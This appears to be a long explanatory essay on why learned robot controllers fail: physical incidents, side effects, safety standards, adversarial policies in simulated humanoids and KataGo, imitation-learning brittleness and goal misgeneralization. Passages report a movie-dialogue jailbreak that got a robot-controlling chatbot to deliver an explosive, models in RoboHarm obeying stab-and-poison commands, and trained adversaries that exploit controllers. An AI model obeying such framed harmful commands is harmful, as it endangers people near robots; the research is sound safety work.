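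The post describes a realistic mechanism, although it is not an investigation. Under a reward for matching poses, like the one for the DeepMind player's getting-up skill, a robot loses no reward for swinging a leg out to the side unless this makes its pose worse. The simulation also had nobody beside the robot whom the leg could hit.

| Case | Harm | Source of the movement | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
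| Engineer, December 2025 | Pain | Copied from a person in real time | Disputed: delay or misjudged distance |
| Man in an audience, February 2026 | Bleeding from the face | Possibly a learned getting-up controller | Accounts differ |
| Boy in Urumqi, June 2026 | Kick to the abdomen, no serious harm reported | Martial-arts performance, means of control unknown | Not established |
| Girl in Xiangyang, reported August 2026 | Facial injuries, four teeth lost | Martial-arts performance, means of control unknown | Not established |

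### The frame problem and the broken vase

Researchers have long tried to work out how a machine could take account of everything relevant without considering everything. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered a version of this problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to describe actions in formal logic so that a program could prove that a plan would work. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. A programmer might need a statement like this for each pairing of an action with a fact that might change. For 20 actions and 50 facts, that makes 1,000 statements, nearly all about things that stay the same. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

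Logicians later found compact ways to state that a fact stays the same unless some action changes it. By then, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) had drawn attention to a broader difficulty. In Dennett's story, a robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. It knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but its bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, and its bomb goes off while it is still adding to the list of things to ignore.

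The DeepMind player never gets stuck reasoning about consequences, because it doesn't reason about them at all. Its designers decided in advance what was relevant and reduced the world outside the robot's body to 22 numbers. This works very well as long as the pitch contains only two robots and a ball. When something else matters, the controller has no way to detect that the 22 numbers leave it out.

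Rewards can also leave things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot may knock over the vase to take the quickest route. The paper calls such damage a negative side effect. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room holds too many other things to list.

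One suggestion is to penalise all change, measured against what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Without that comparison, the penalty would also give the robot a reason to stop people from moving things. On the soccer pitch, if the robot caused a child to fall over, that would count as a change even if no designer had thought of children. But the ball moving into the goal is also a change, so the designers still have to specify which changes they want. Setting the penalty too high would make standing still the robot's best policy.

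A general penalty of this kind changes only the reward. For the robot to learn not to knock people over, the simulator must also contain people, and the controller must be able to detect them.

### Models that recognise hazards

A robot that recognised hazards by itself would not need a designer to list them. It would have to do more than detect obstacles, because the same movement can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. According to a project page from Carnegie Mellon University, a robot arm can safely move fast through empty space but not near a human hand, and can safely pour water into a cup but not near a power outlet.

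Large models trained on text and images have gained much of this knowledge. Google DeepMind's researchers measure it with a group of tests called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) describes the original version, which uses dangerous situations generated from real images and hospital injury reports. The best combination of model and written rules reached 84.3% agreement with the desired answers. A newer version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a model can detect that a command will lead to harm. Google DeepMind introduced it in 2026 along with Gemini Robotics 2, a model that controls a humanoid's whole body, according to 24sata's *VIDEO Google ima novi Gemini model za robote*.

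Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November 2026, is meant to answer questions about hazards and also to avoid them while moving, which is harder. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that its developers trained it to notice people, babies and pets, as well as risks from fire and chemicals. The model changes the robot's path while the robot works. In Google's own evaluations, this raised safe completion of tasks by 33% around obstacles and by 43% around people, according to NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe*.

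Those are large gains, but NDTV gives no starting rate. If 60% of the tasks near people had been safe and successful before, a 43% increase would bring the figure to 86%, leaving about one attempt in seven unsafe or incomplete. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot might make 10,000 movements in a day, so even one that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes.

Tests by outsiders have exposed weaknesses in similar models. In September 2026, the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three AI models controlled pairs of real robot arms and received five kinds of dangerous instruction. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, according to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026). One model refused a single task 20 times, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals (0.7%).

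RoboHarm tests whether robots obey bad orders, not whether they notice a child who wanders in. Another of Robocurve's results is more relevant to a pitch. Știrile ProTV reports that robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the researchers deliberately made the camera images unclear. Glare or a dirty lens can stop a model that relies on a camera from recognising a person, and the robot may carry on moving.

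People can also get a model to follow instructions it would normally refuse by changing how they word them. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* describes how researchers framed their instructions as movie dialogue and got a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device.

Google DeepMind's models can detect people who enter the robot's working area, and the company designs them to stop when this happens. But it warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

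### Protective layers outside the controller

Engineers call a function safety-rated when they have assessed how often it is likely to fail and designed it so that its failures leave the machine in a safe state. This is much easier for a simple device than for a neural network. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* therefore argues for protective layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. The layer can override the controller, but not vice versa.

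Factories have used this approach for decades. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and its 2025 edition is the first full revision since 2011. It now refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots". A robot arm that is safe with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a knife, so the assessment has to cover the tool, the task and the place as well as the machine. The new edition also includes an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, on limiting the force of collisions and keeping robots at a distance from people.

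Force limits depend on the part of the body. For an adult's abdomen, ISO/TS 15066 allows 110 newtons of steady pressure and twice that in a brief impact. It estimates the force of an impact as

force = speed × √(μk)

Here k is the stiffness of that part of the body, 10,000 newtons per metre for the abdomen, and μ combines the masses of the person and the robot: 1/μ = 1/(person's mass) + 1/(robot's moving mass). The specification uses 40 kg for the person's torso. If the robot's moving leg has an effective mass of 3 kg, which is a guess, μ is about 2.8 kg and the force is about 167 newtons for each metre per second of speed. The force reaches the limit of 220 newtons at 1.3 m/s, and a kick at 5 m/s would exert more than 800 newtons.

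A convincing martial-arts kick is faster than that, so a force limit would in effect ban the routine within reach of an audience. The figures are for adult workers, and the specification gives no acceptable force for a moving impact to the face, where the girl in Xiangyang was hit.

Distance monitoring allows faster movement as long as nobody is near. The robot has to stop before a person can reach it, and the standard calculation assumes that people approach at 1.6 m/s. Suppose a humanoid is walking at 1 m/s, its safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then needs 0.4 seconds to stop:

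person's approach: 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m

robot before braking: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m

robot while braking: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 m

The robot must therefore begin to stop when the person is 1.1 m away, plus a margin for sensor error and outstretched arms. The monitor doesn't have to distinguish a child from a chair or a dog. It would have responded to the child in the thought experiment without any change to the controller's training.

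But a monitor this simple cannot tell a child from an opponent. Soccer players spend much of a match within 1.1 m of each other, so the robots would keep stopping. The designers could exempt anything that looks like a robot, but the monitor would then depend on recognition again. It also needs working sensors of its own, and it may miss a person hidden behind another robot.

A model that recognises hazards and a separate protective layer, such as a distance monitor, fail in different circumstances. The model can tell a hot drink from a cold one, which the monitor cannot, but clever instructions cannot trick the monitor. Google DeepMind therefore uses protection at several levels. Independent layers have a long record on factory arms bolted to the floor, but a much shorter one on robots that walk.

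### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An emergency stop is the simplest protective layer, but it is harder to apply to a humanoid than to a robot arm. Machine safety standards define three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, while category 2 brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it ends with the motors unpowered.

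When an emergency stop button cuts power to the motors, a factory arm holds its position with brakes, but a humanoid falls over because it needs its motors to keep correcting its posture. A Booster T1 walking at 1 m/s has 15 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass is 0.6 m above the floor, a fall releases about 177 joules, nearly 12 times as much. If the robot toppled stiffly, like a pole, its head would hit the floor, or a child, at about 6 m/s. The joints would give way and weaken the impact, but the fall could still injure someone the button was meant to protect.

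Leaving the power on is also risky, because the robot then depends on the same balance controller that may have caused the emergency. A compromise is to have the robot kneel or sit before the power goes off, but this takes time and works only if the robot still controls its legs. A robot that is already falling, like the G1 in February, can't do this.

Standards writers are working on this problem in a draft, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning legged or wheeled machines that must keep adjusting to stay upright. ISO 10218 was written mainly for machines that stay where they are when the power goes off, so the draft has to define a safe stop for machines that don't.

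Both documents are about industrial workplaces, but other rules come closer to public settings. ISO 13482 deals with personal-care robots that touch people, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation covers software and machine-learning components that perform safety functions, as Fair Observer's *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World* explains. Neither clearly covers a kung fu show at a museum.

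After the Urumqi incident, Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, called for keeping robots away from children until the robots are safe. At a show, this could be done with a barrier placed far enough from the robot. A robot 1.2 m tall has legs about 0.6 m long, so a rope 1 m away would keep children out of reach of a kick. The robot could still fall on them, though, and it can also walk towards the rope.

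## Opponents unlike those met in training

The DeepMind player receives its opponent's position and speed, but it learned how to respond to them by playing a narrow range of opponents. Apart from one untrained player, they were all earlier copies of the learner, with the same body and reward. A robot trained this way becomes good at beating the opponents its training produces, which are a small part of those it could meet.

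### What self-play covers

Training against a pool of opponents raises the average return over that pool:

average return = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + p₃R₃ + …

Here p₁ is the share of attempts against the first opponent, R₁ is the return against it, and so on. An opponent outside the pool has a share of zero, so a weakness against it doesn't lower the overall return in training. A weakness against a rare opponent lowers it very little. If a player wins 90% of its matches against the usual opponents, and 10% against one it meets once in 1,000 matches, it still wins 89.92% overall.

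A practical advantage of self-play is that the opponents are copies of the learner, so they start out weak. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that a strong opponent could dominate a beginner so thoroughly that the beginner would rarely touch the ball.

A player that trains only against the latest copy of itself can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. If its opponent always chooses rock, it learns to choose paper. Its next opponent is a copy that chooses paper, so it learns scissors, and then rock again. Training against a pool of past copies reduces this cycling. Suppose half the copies choose rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, and that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Paper then earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2. The learner therefore chooses paper, and a copy that does so joins the pool. Over many rounds the three choices approach a third each, a mixture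 that no opponent can beat on average.

Mathematicians have proved that this procedure, called fictitious play, works for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But the proof assumes that the learner finds the best reply in every round. With limited computing time, the learner finds only an approximate best reply, and *DiffFP* (2025) notes that the pool fills up with under-trained players.

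### How the DeepMind team chose opponents

Haarnoja and colleagues kept only the first quarter of the saved copies in the pool of opponents, so after 100 copies the learner played against the oldest 25 and the untrained player. Drawing opponents from all the copies made learning unstable and produced worse players. Learning was sometimes unstable even with the restricted pool.

A mixed pool also makes it harder for the critic to estimate the value of a position, because the same position is worth more against a weak opponent than against a strong one. The researchers therefore gave the critic a number identifying the opponent. The controller does not receive this number, so it can respond to an opponent's style only through the opponent's current position and velocity.

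In the test, each player faced each of six fixed opponents 100 times, and a draw counted as half a win. The team had trained the six in various ways, and one was the finished player itself. Players trained by self-play did slightly better than players trained directly against those six, which suggests that self-play taught more than how to beat particular opponents. But because the six were fixed, they could not learn to exploit a player's weaknesses during the test.

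*ARAC* (2025) makes a broader claim on similar evidence, stating that self-play helps a player cope with opponents it has not met before. Its self-play tests set the newest player against its starting version and other stages of the same training run, all closely related to it. According to *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026), self-play searches for the most robust way to play, and finding all the ways to beat a given opponent takes a separate search.

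### A goalkeeper that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran such a search on simulated humanoids. They used players that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps and that were among the best of their kind at the time. They froze each player's controller and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The new opponent received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. They could observe what the frozen player did but did not use the inner workings of its network.

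In Kick and Defend, a penalty contest, one humanoid tries to shoot the ball between the posts. The other, the goalkeeper, wins if it stays near the goal and the ball does not go in. Each player's observations include the positions of the other's joints.

The trained goalkeepers dropped to the ground and lay in contorted positions, never standing up, instead of learning to block shots. The kickers then usually failed to score. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022) reports that goalkeepers trained against three different kickers won 79%, 93% and 84% of 1,000 games each. Against the kickers they had not trained with, they won only 31–63%, so each had learned the weaknesses of one kicker. Lying down was not always the best approach, as an ordinary goalkeeper beat the first kicker in 90% of games.

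In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 48% of games. An adversarial blocker, trained to beat this particular runner, won 87% by lying on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

### Hiding the opponent

The researchers then hid the opponent from the frozen player by replacing the opponent's position in its observation with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The controller, the opponent and the physics stayed the same. As expected, ordinary blockers did better against the "blind" player, winning 78% of games, but the adversarial blocker's win rate fell from 87% to 1%.

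If the blocker had been winning by getting in the way, hiding it from the runner would not have helped. The test therefore shows that the blocker won because its posture changed the numbers in the runner's observation, and the runner's network responded to them with bad movements. The runner fell because it observed its opponent, which is the opposite of the problem in the earlier thought experiment, where a child was in danger because the observation left the child out.

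The averages below, calculated from Gleave's figures for the three kickers, show the same effect in Kick and Defend.

| Goalkeeper | Games won when the kicker observes it | Games won when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to beat that kicker | 85% | 22% |
| Ordinary | 55% | 53% |
| Moving at random | 35% | 19% |
| Limp | 35% | 18% |

Being able to observe an ordinary goalkeeper made almost no difference to the kickers, but a limp goalkeeper won about twice as often when they could observe it. Players trained by self-play seldom face a goalkeeper lying on the ground, so part of the adversarial goalkeepers' success may come from distribution shift, a difference between the situations a controller met in training and those it meets later.

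Unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the results in You Shall Not Pass, where a blocker moving at random won 3% of games and a limp one won 1%. Gleave and colleagues also measured how unusual the activity inside the runner's network was. The random blocker caused activity nearly as unusual as the adversarial one did, yet it rarely won. The adversarial blocker's training had found particular strange postures that made this runner fall.

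The evidence is weaker for a third game, sumo, although Gleave and colleagues describe the trend as similar. A sumo player loses if it falls, so the adversarial players could not lie down and instead knelt in the middle of the ring. They won 87%, 63% and 44% of games against three players. When the three players could not see the kneeling opponent, it won 87%, 39% and 75%, so hiding it made no difference to the first player, helped the second and hurt the third.

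Gleave and colleagues suspected that a player is easier to mislead when its opponent controls more of its observation. In sumo between humanoids, 24 of the numbers a player observes describe its opponent's posture. In sumo between four-legged robots, only 15 do, and adversarial players won only 6–11% of games. Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the low win rate.

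The DeepMind player observes only four numbers about its opponent, none of which describes posture. An opponent lying down looks the same to it as one standing in the same spot. Lying down should therefore not confuse the player, though an opponent might still mislead it by moving unusually, or trip it.

### Retraining against the opponent that won

An obvious defence is to let the losing player practise against the opponent that beat it. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner in two ways, once against only the adversarial blocker and once against a mixture of the adversarial and the ordinary one. They then trained a new adversarial blocker against each retrained runner. The table shows how often the blocker won.

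| Runner | First adversarial blocker | New adversarial blocker | Ordinary blocker | Limp blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | – | 48% | 1% |
| Retrained on the adversarial blocker only | 9% | 99% | 84% | 18% |
| Retrained on both | 11% | 88% | 57% | 6% |

Retraining worked against the blocker the runner had practised against, but not against a new one. The runner that practised only against the adversarial blocker also lost much of its skill against ordinary ones. Practising against the mixed pool avoided most of this loss.

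The defence changed how the blockers won. The new ones lay where the runner would trip over them. They also beat the original runner when it was blind, in 83% and 70% of games, which is consistent with physical obstruction. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining had removed the confusion, and that more rounds with more varied opponents might protect a player further.

Gleave later tested training against a population of opponents in two simpler games. This training did not prevent the attack, but the attacker needed more computation to succeed.

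Newer methods also cover games in which players share a score. In these games, a player trained to make its partner fail can succeed by not doing anything useful, which reveals nothing about the partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a training method that prevents this self-sabotage and still finds failures in players that have already been trained. This could matter for robot teams, whose members have to cope with unfamiliar teammates as well as opponents.

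### Evidence from Go

The simulated humanoids played far worse than people, so their weaknesses might have been due to poor skill. To test this, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by self-play and looks ahead before each move. It is much stronger than any human when it uses 4,096 look-ahead steps, called visits, per move.

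The researchers first trained an opponent that got KataGo, a Go program, to end the game too early when KataGo played without look-ahead. A hand-written rule stopped this, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The researchers then trained another opponent against the patched version, using about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, yet amateurs could beat it.

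This opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More look-ahead helps, but even with 10 million search visits per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a post about the result. A group of stones survives as long as it has liberties, which are empty points next to it. Wu thinks the network counts liberties by passing subtotals from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the subtotals can travel around it and be counted again, so the group looks safer than it is. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few for self-play to teach the network a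 better method.

Since December 2022, Wu has started a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was to alternate nine times between training an attacker and retraining the program. The other was to build a new program on a transformer, a network design that can relate distant points on the board directly. They trained new attackers against each program.

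| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 version | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Transformer network | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All four attackers used rings. The transformer's failure suggests that the flaw comes from self-play or from neural networks in general, not from one network design. Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. That version gave away two stones for no benefit and lost 91% of games at 512 visits.

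The defences made attacks harder. Against the program with nine rounds of retraining, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, but never more than 4% at 4,096 visits. Training the attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program. In each round of retraining, the program had quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that more efficient ways to generate varied attacks might eventually make a program safe.

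Training may need an enormous variety of examples. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu explains that rings differ in size, in what they enclose and in how many liberties each group has, among other things. An attacker usually finds one or two combinations that work and has little reason to look for more, so retraining on those leaves the rest untested.

A Go program should be easier to defend against unfamiliar opponents than a soccer robot, because it has exact information about the whole board and its opponent has a limited choice of moves. A humanoid opponent can put its body into a practically unlimited number of positions. But losing a single group can decide a game of Go, whereas a soccer robot that falls over can get up and carry on.

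### How much a purpose-built opponent proves

One can object that we learn little about ordinary use from these opponents, because they practised for millions of steps against a frozen copy of one player, which no normal opponent gets to do. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* made a similar point about the large amount of computing behind the Go attack. The post's author replied that chess players also use computers to prepare for a particular rival, and that their wins still count.

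Enthusiasts and professionals had used the Go program KataGo since 2019, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its flaw before they did. The flaw had been there throughout, but years of ordinary games had not exposed it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacking program's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

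The objection is right that such failures are rare in ordinary play. An attacker that beats KataGo in 97% of their games does not make it unreliable for analysing normal games. If large rings occur in fewer than one ordinary game in 1,000, they can make the program lose at most that share of those games. The risk grows when somebody, such as a rival team, has a reason to look for weaknesses and can get a copy of the controller to practise against.

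Some unusual opponents also appear unplanned in robot soccer. Goalkeepers fall over, and the kickers in Gleave's figures did worse when they could observe a limp goalkeeper than when they could not. A designer can add a limp goalkeeper to the pool of training opponents without training an adversary. The DeepMind team had in effect done this by keeping in the pool the untrained player, which could not stay on its feet.

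## Robots trained on demonstrations that repeat a motion out of place

The soccer players learned from rewards, even when recordings of people shaped their movements. Many robots that handle everyday objects learn without rewards, through imitation learning. A person performs a task many times, often by steering the robot remotely, and a network learns to predict what the person did at each moment. These robots have no reward to exploit. Their typical error is to repeat a demonstrated motion after the reason for it has gone.

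### From camera images to movements

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. For each moment of a recording, a network takes in what the robot sensed and predicts the movement the person made. Training adjusts the network until its predictions come close to the recorded movements.

Many of these robots now run on vision-language-action models. Engineers make these models by taking a network that already relates images to text and training it further to produce movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion coefficients. It receives images from up to four cameras, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "peel vegetables". It produces a chunk of 50 movement commands, which covers one second on most of the team's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands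 and then switches to a new chunk.

Training raises the average, over all the recordings, of approximately

log π(recorded movements | images, joint positions, instruction)

Here π is the probability that the controller assigns to the recorded movements, given the robot's sensor readings and its instructions. The formula doesn't measure whether the vegetables end up peeled. If a bottle is always to the left of a basket in the recordings, "grasp the bottle" and "grasp whatever is to the left of the basket" predict the same movements and get the same score.

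### Familiar tables, unfamiliar tables

The usual test for these models is LIBERO, a set of 40 tasks in which a simulated arm handles household objects. Many models succeed in more than 90% of attempts. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible changes in where the objects start. A robot could do well by replaying what it had memorised.

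The researchers therefore changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings, and gave three models 50 attempts at each task. When they moved the objects or slightly altered the task, success rates mostly fell to zero or close to it. The best result after these changes came from π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, which succeeded in 38% of attempts in one group of tasks after the objects had moved.

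In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they typed "fdsgfdsgsd" as the instruction, it still fetched the salad dressing. The robot grasped at empty air partly because its training recordings show successful grasps, not a person waiting because an object is missing.

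*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates of three that did well on the original tasks.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting posture | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
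| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |

Rewording the instructions did fairly little harm. To check whether this was because the models understood language well, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether. On the tasks that differ mainly in which object to pick up, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before. When they told robots to fetch a different object on the same table, success fell almost to zero. One robot, told to pick up the butter, picked up the alphabet soup it had fetched in training. The robots did need their cameras, since they almost always failed when given black images. For several models, moving the target did far more damage than adding other objects, so these models had apparently learned where to reach more than which object to reach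 for.

Fei and colleagues then built a public benchmark of 10,030 changed tasks. They left out tasks that nearly every model could solve, so models score somewhat lower on it than they would on a random selection of such changes.

### Do newer models still do this?

Robots trained on demonstrations can learn to ignore language instructions because, in many training sets, the scene already reveals the task. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

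In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much information an instruction adds to what the scene already shows about the task. If 16 equally common tasks share one scene, the instruction has to supply log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If a scene allows only one task, the instruction supplies none. The LIBERO benchmark averages 0.88 bits. The researchers built scenes that average 3.78 bits and trained nine models on them.

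In these scenes the models needed the instruction to choose the right object. On tasks involving spatial relations, such as picking the object to the left of another, π0.5 chose the right target 99.1% of the time with the original instruction and 16.0% with a blank one. When Guo and colleagues swapped the objects' positions and kept the instruction, its score fell to 45.5%, and the older π0's fell from 98.2% to zero. The models had apparently learned to treat each instruction as a label for a memorised motion. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and 6 of 40 with new instructions about the same objects, although the two sets also contained different tasks.

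*LangGap* (2026) located the weakness more precisely by leaving the table as it was and changing one part of the instruction. π0.5 succeeded in 29.3% of attempts when the instruction named a different object, and in none when it named a different destination.

In *LIBERO-MOR* (November 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images and delayed commands. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. When the researchers added distracting text to the instruction, two models failed almost every time, while the other five kept roughly 60–73% of their normal success rate.

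Other results show clear progress. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that predicts both how the scene will change and how the robot should move. The model scored 98.2% on LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus. With altered starting postures it scored 96.2%, compared with 46.2% for the best model in Fei and colleagues' original comparison. It still has difficulty with new camera viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects.

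Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could follow instructions that contradicted its training data. In that data, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, π0.7 did much better than its predecessors. Guo and colleagues did not include π0.7 in their comparison, so it is unclear how well it would perform with swapped objects.

### Small errors that grow

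One cause of these failures is that demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so the recordings seldom show how to recover from one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let ε be the chance of a wrong movement at each step on the demonstrated path, and T the number of steps. A robot that always got straight back on the path would make about Tε mistakes. In a bad case, the first mistake takes it somewhere that no recording covers, and every later step is wrong too. A mistake at the first step then costs T wrong steps, one at the second step costs T − 1, and so on:

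ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2

If ε is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps, this gives about 5 wrong steps instead of 0.1. A task twice as long gives about 20. Ross and Bagnell's general limit, T²ε, also quadruples when the length doubles.

For example, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a person's laps, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Adding more laps did not reduce the number of times it fell off the track, because the laps were all very similar and it could not learn from them how to recover. In *Super Mario Bros.*, another program often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied always jumped from a distance, so it had no example of what to do right next to an obstacle.

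Chunks of movements reduce this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that errors can grow exponentially when movements are continuous, and proves that chunks prevent this under certain conditions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that controllers which decide at every step, but from older observations, do about as well, so the benefit apparently doesn't come from making fewer decisions. However, a new image can't change the robot's movement until the next chunk begins. For π0.7, that is 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on most robots.

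### A cue that accompanied the right action

A robot may also learn to react to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict most of the braking in the recordings from this light alone. On the road, the light comes on only if the network itself brakes, so the network does not brake and the car drives towards a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard solves the problem because this car, unlike the soccer robot that could not detect the child, receives too much information.

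The car is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in video games by showing the player's previous action on the screen. In *Pong*, the network that received this information predicted the expert's recorded actions better than the network without it, but played worse. They also cite a simulated driving experiment in which a network given the car's recent path needed more than twice as many interventions as one that was not.

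*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common problem in which the network learns to repeat the previous movement, because a person's next movement usually resembles it. A robot that has stopped may then stay stopped.

Recordings alone often don't show whether a cue causes an action or only accompanies the cause. To find out by experiment, someone can switch the brake light on by hand and check whether the human driver brakes. Replacing the salad dressing with soup was a similar experiment on a robot, and it showed that the bottle's usual position was enough to trigger the grasp.

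### The wrong goal, pursued well

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied controllers that keep their skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose. These controllers learned from correct rewards, so the problem is not limited to imitation.

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

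Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, the controller must earn little reward in the new setting, and its behaviour must be more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is merely a fixed set of responses. The second condition excludes a character that just runs into walls.

The reward often does not determine which goal a controller learns. In another game, the researchers trained a mouse to reach a yellow line in a maze, and training never required it to choose between colour and shape. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

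### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Consider a hypothetical soccer player that learned from recordings in which its team always attacked the east goal, in front of a red wall. At half-time the teams change ends. What the robot still does well helps to identify the fault:

| After the change of ends | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| It dribbles and shoots as well as before, but into its own net | Wrong goal |
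| It heads for the correct net, but stumbles or miskicks | Lost skill |
| It wanders about or stands still | Probably a lost skill, but the goal is unclear |

Engineers would need to record how well the robot plays separately from which way it shoots. If it falls no more often and kicks as hard and as straight as before, its skills are intact. The engineers could then move the red wall to the west end. If the robot now shoots west, it has learned to aim at the wall, and if it still shoots east, it has learned a direction. Langosco and colleagues ran comparable tests on CoinRun, and the results favoured "go right" over "go to the wall". The engineers should also check the robot's estimate of its own position, because an error there could produce the same own goal even if the robot is aiming for the correct end.

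The DeepMind player should not have this problem, because it receives the goals' positions relative to itself. On a symmetrical pitch, those positions cover the same values whichever goal it attacks.

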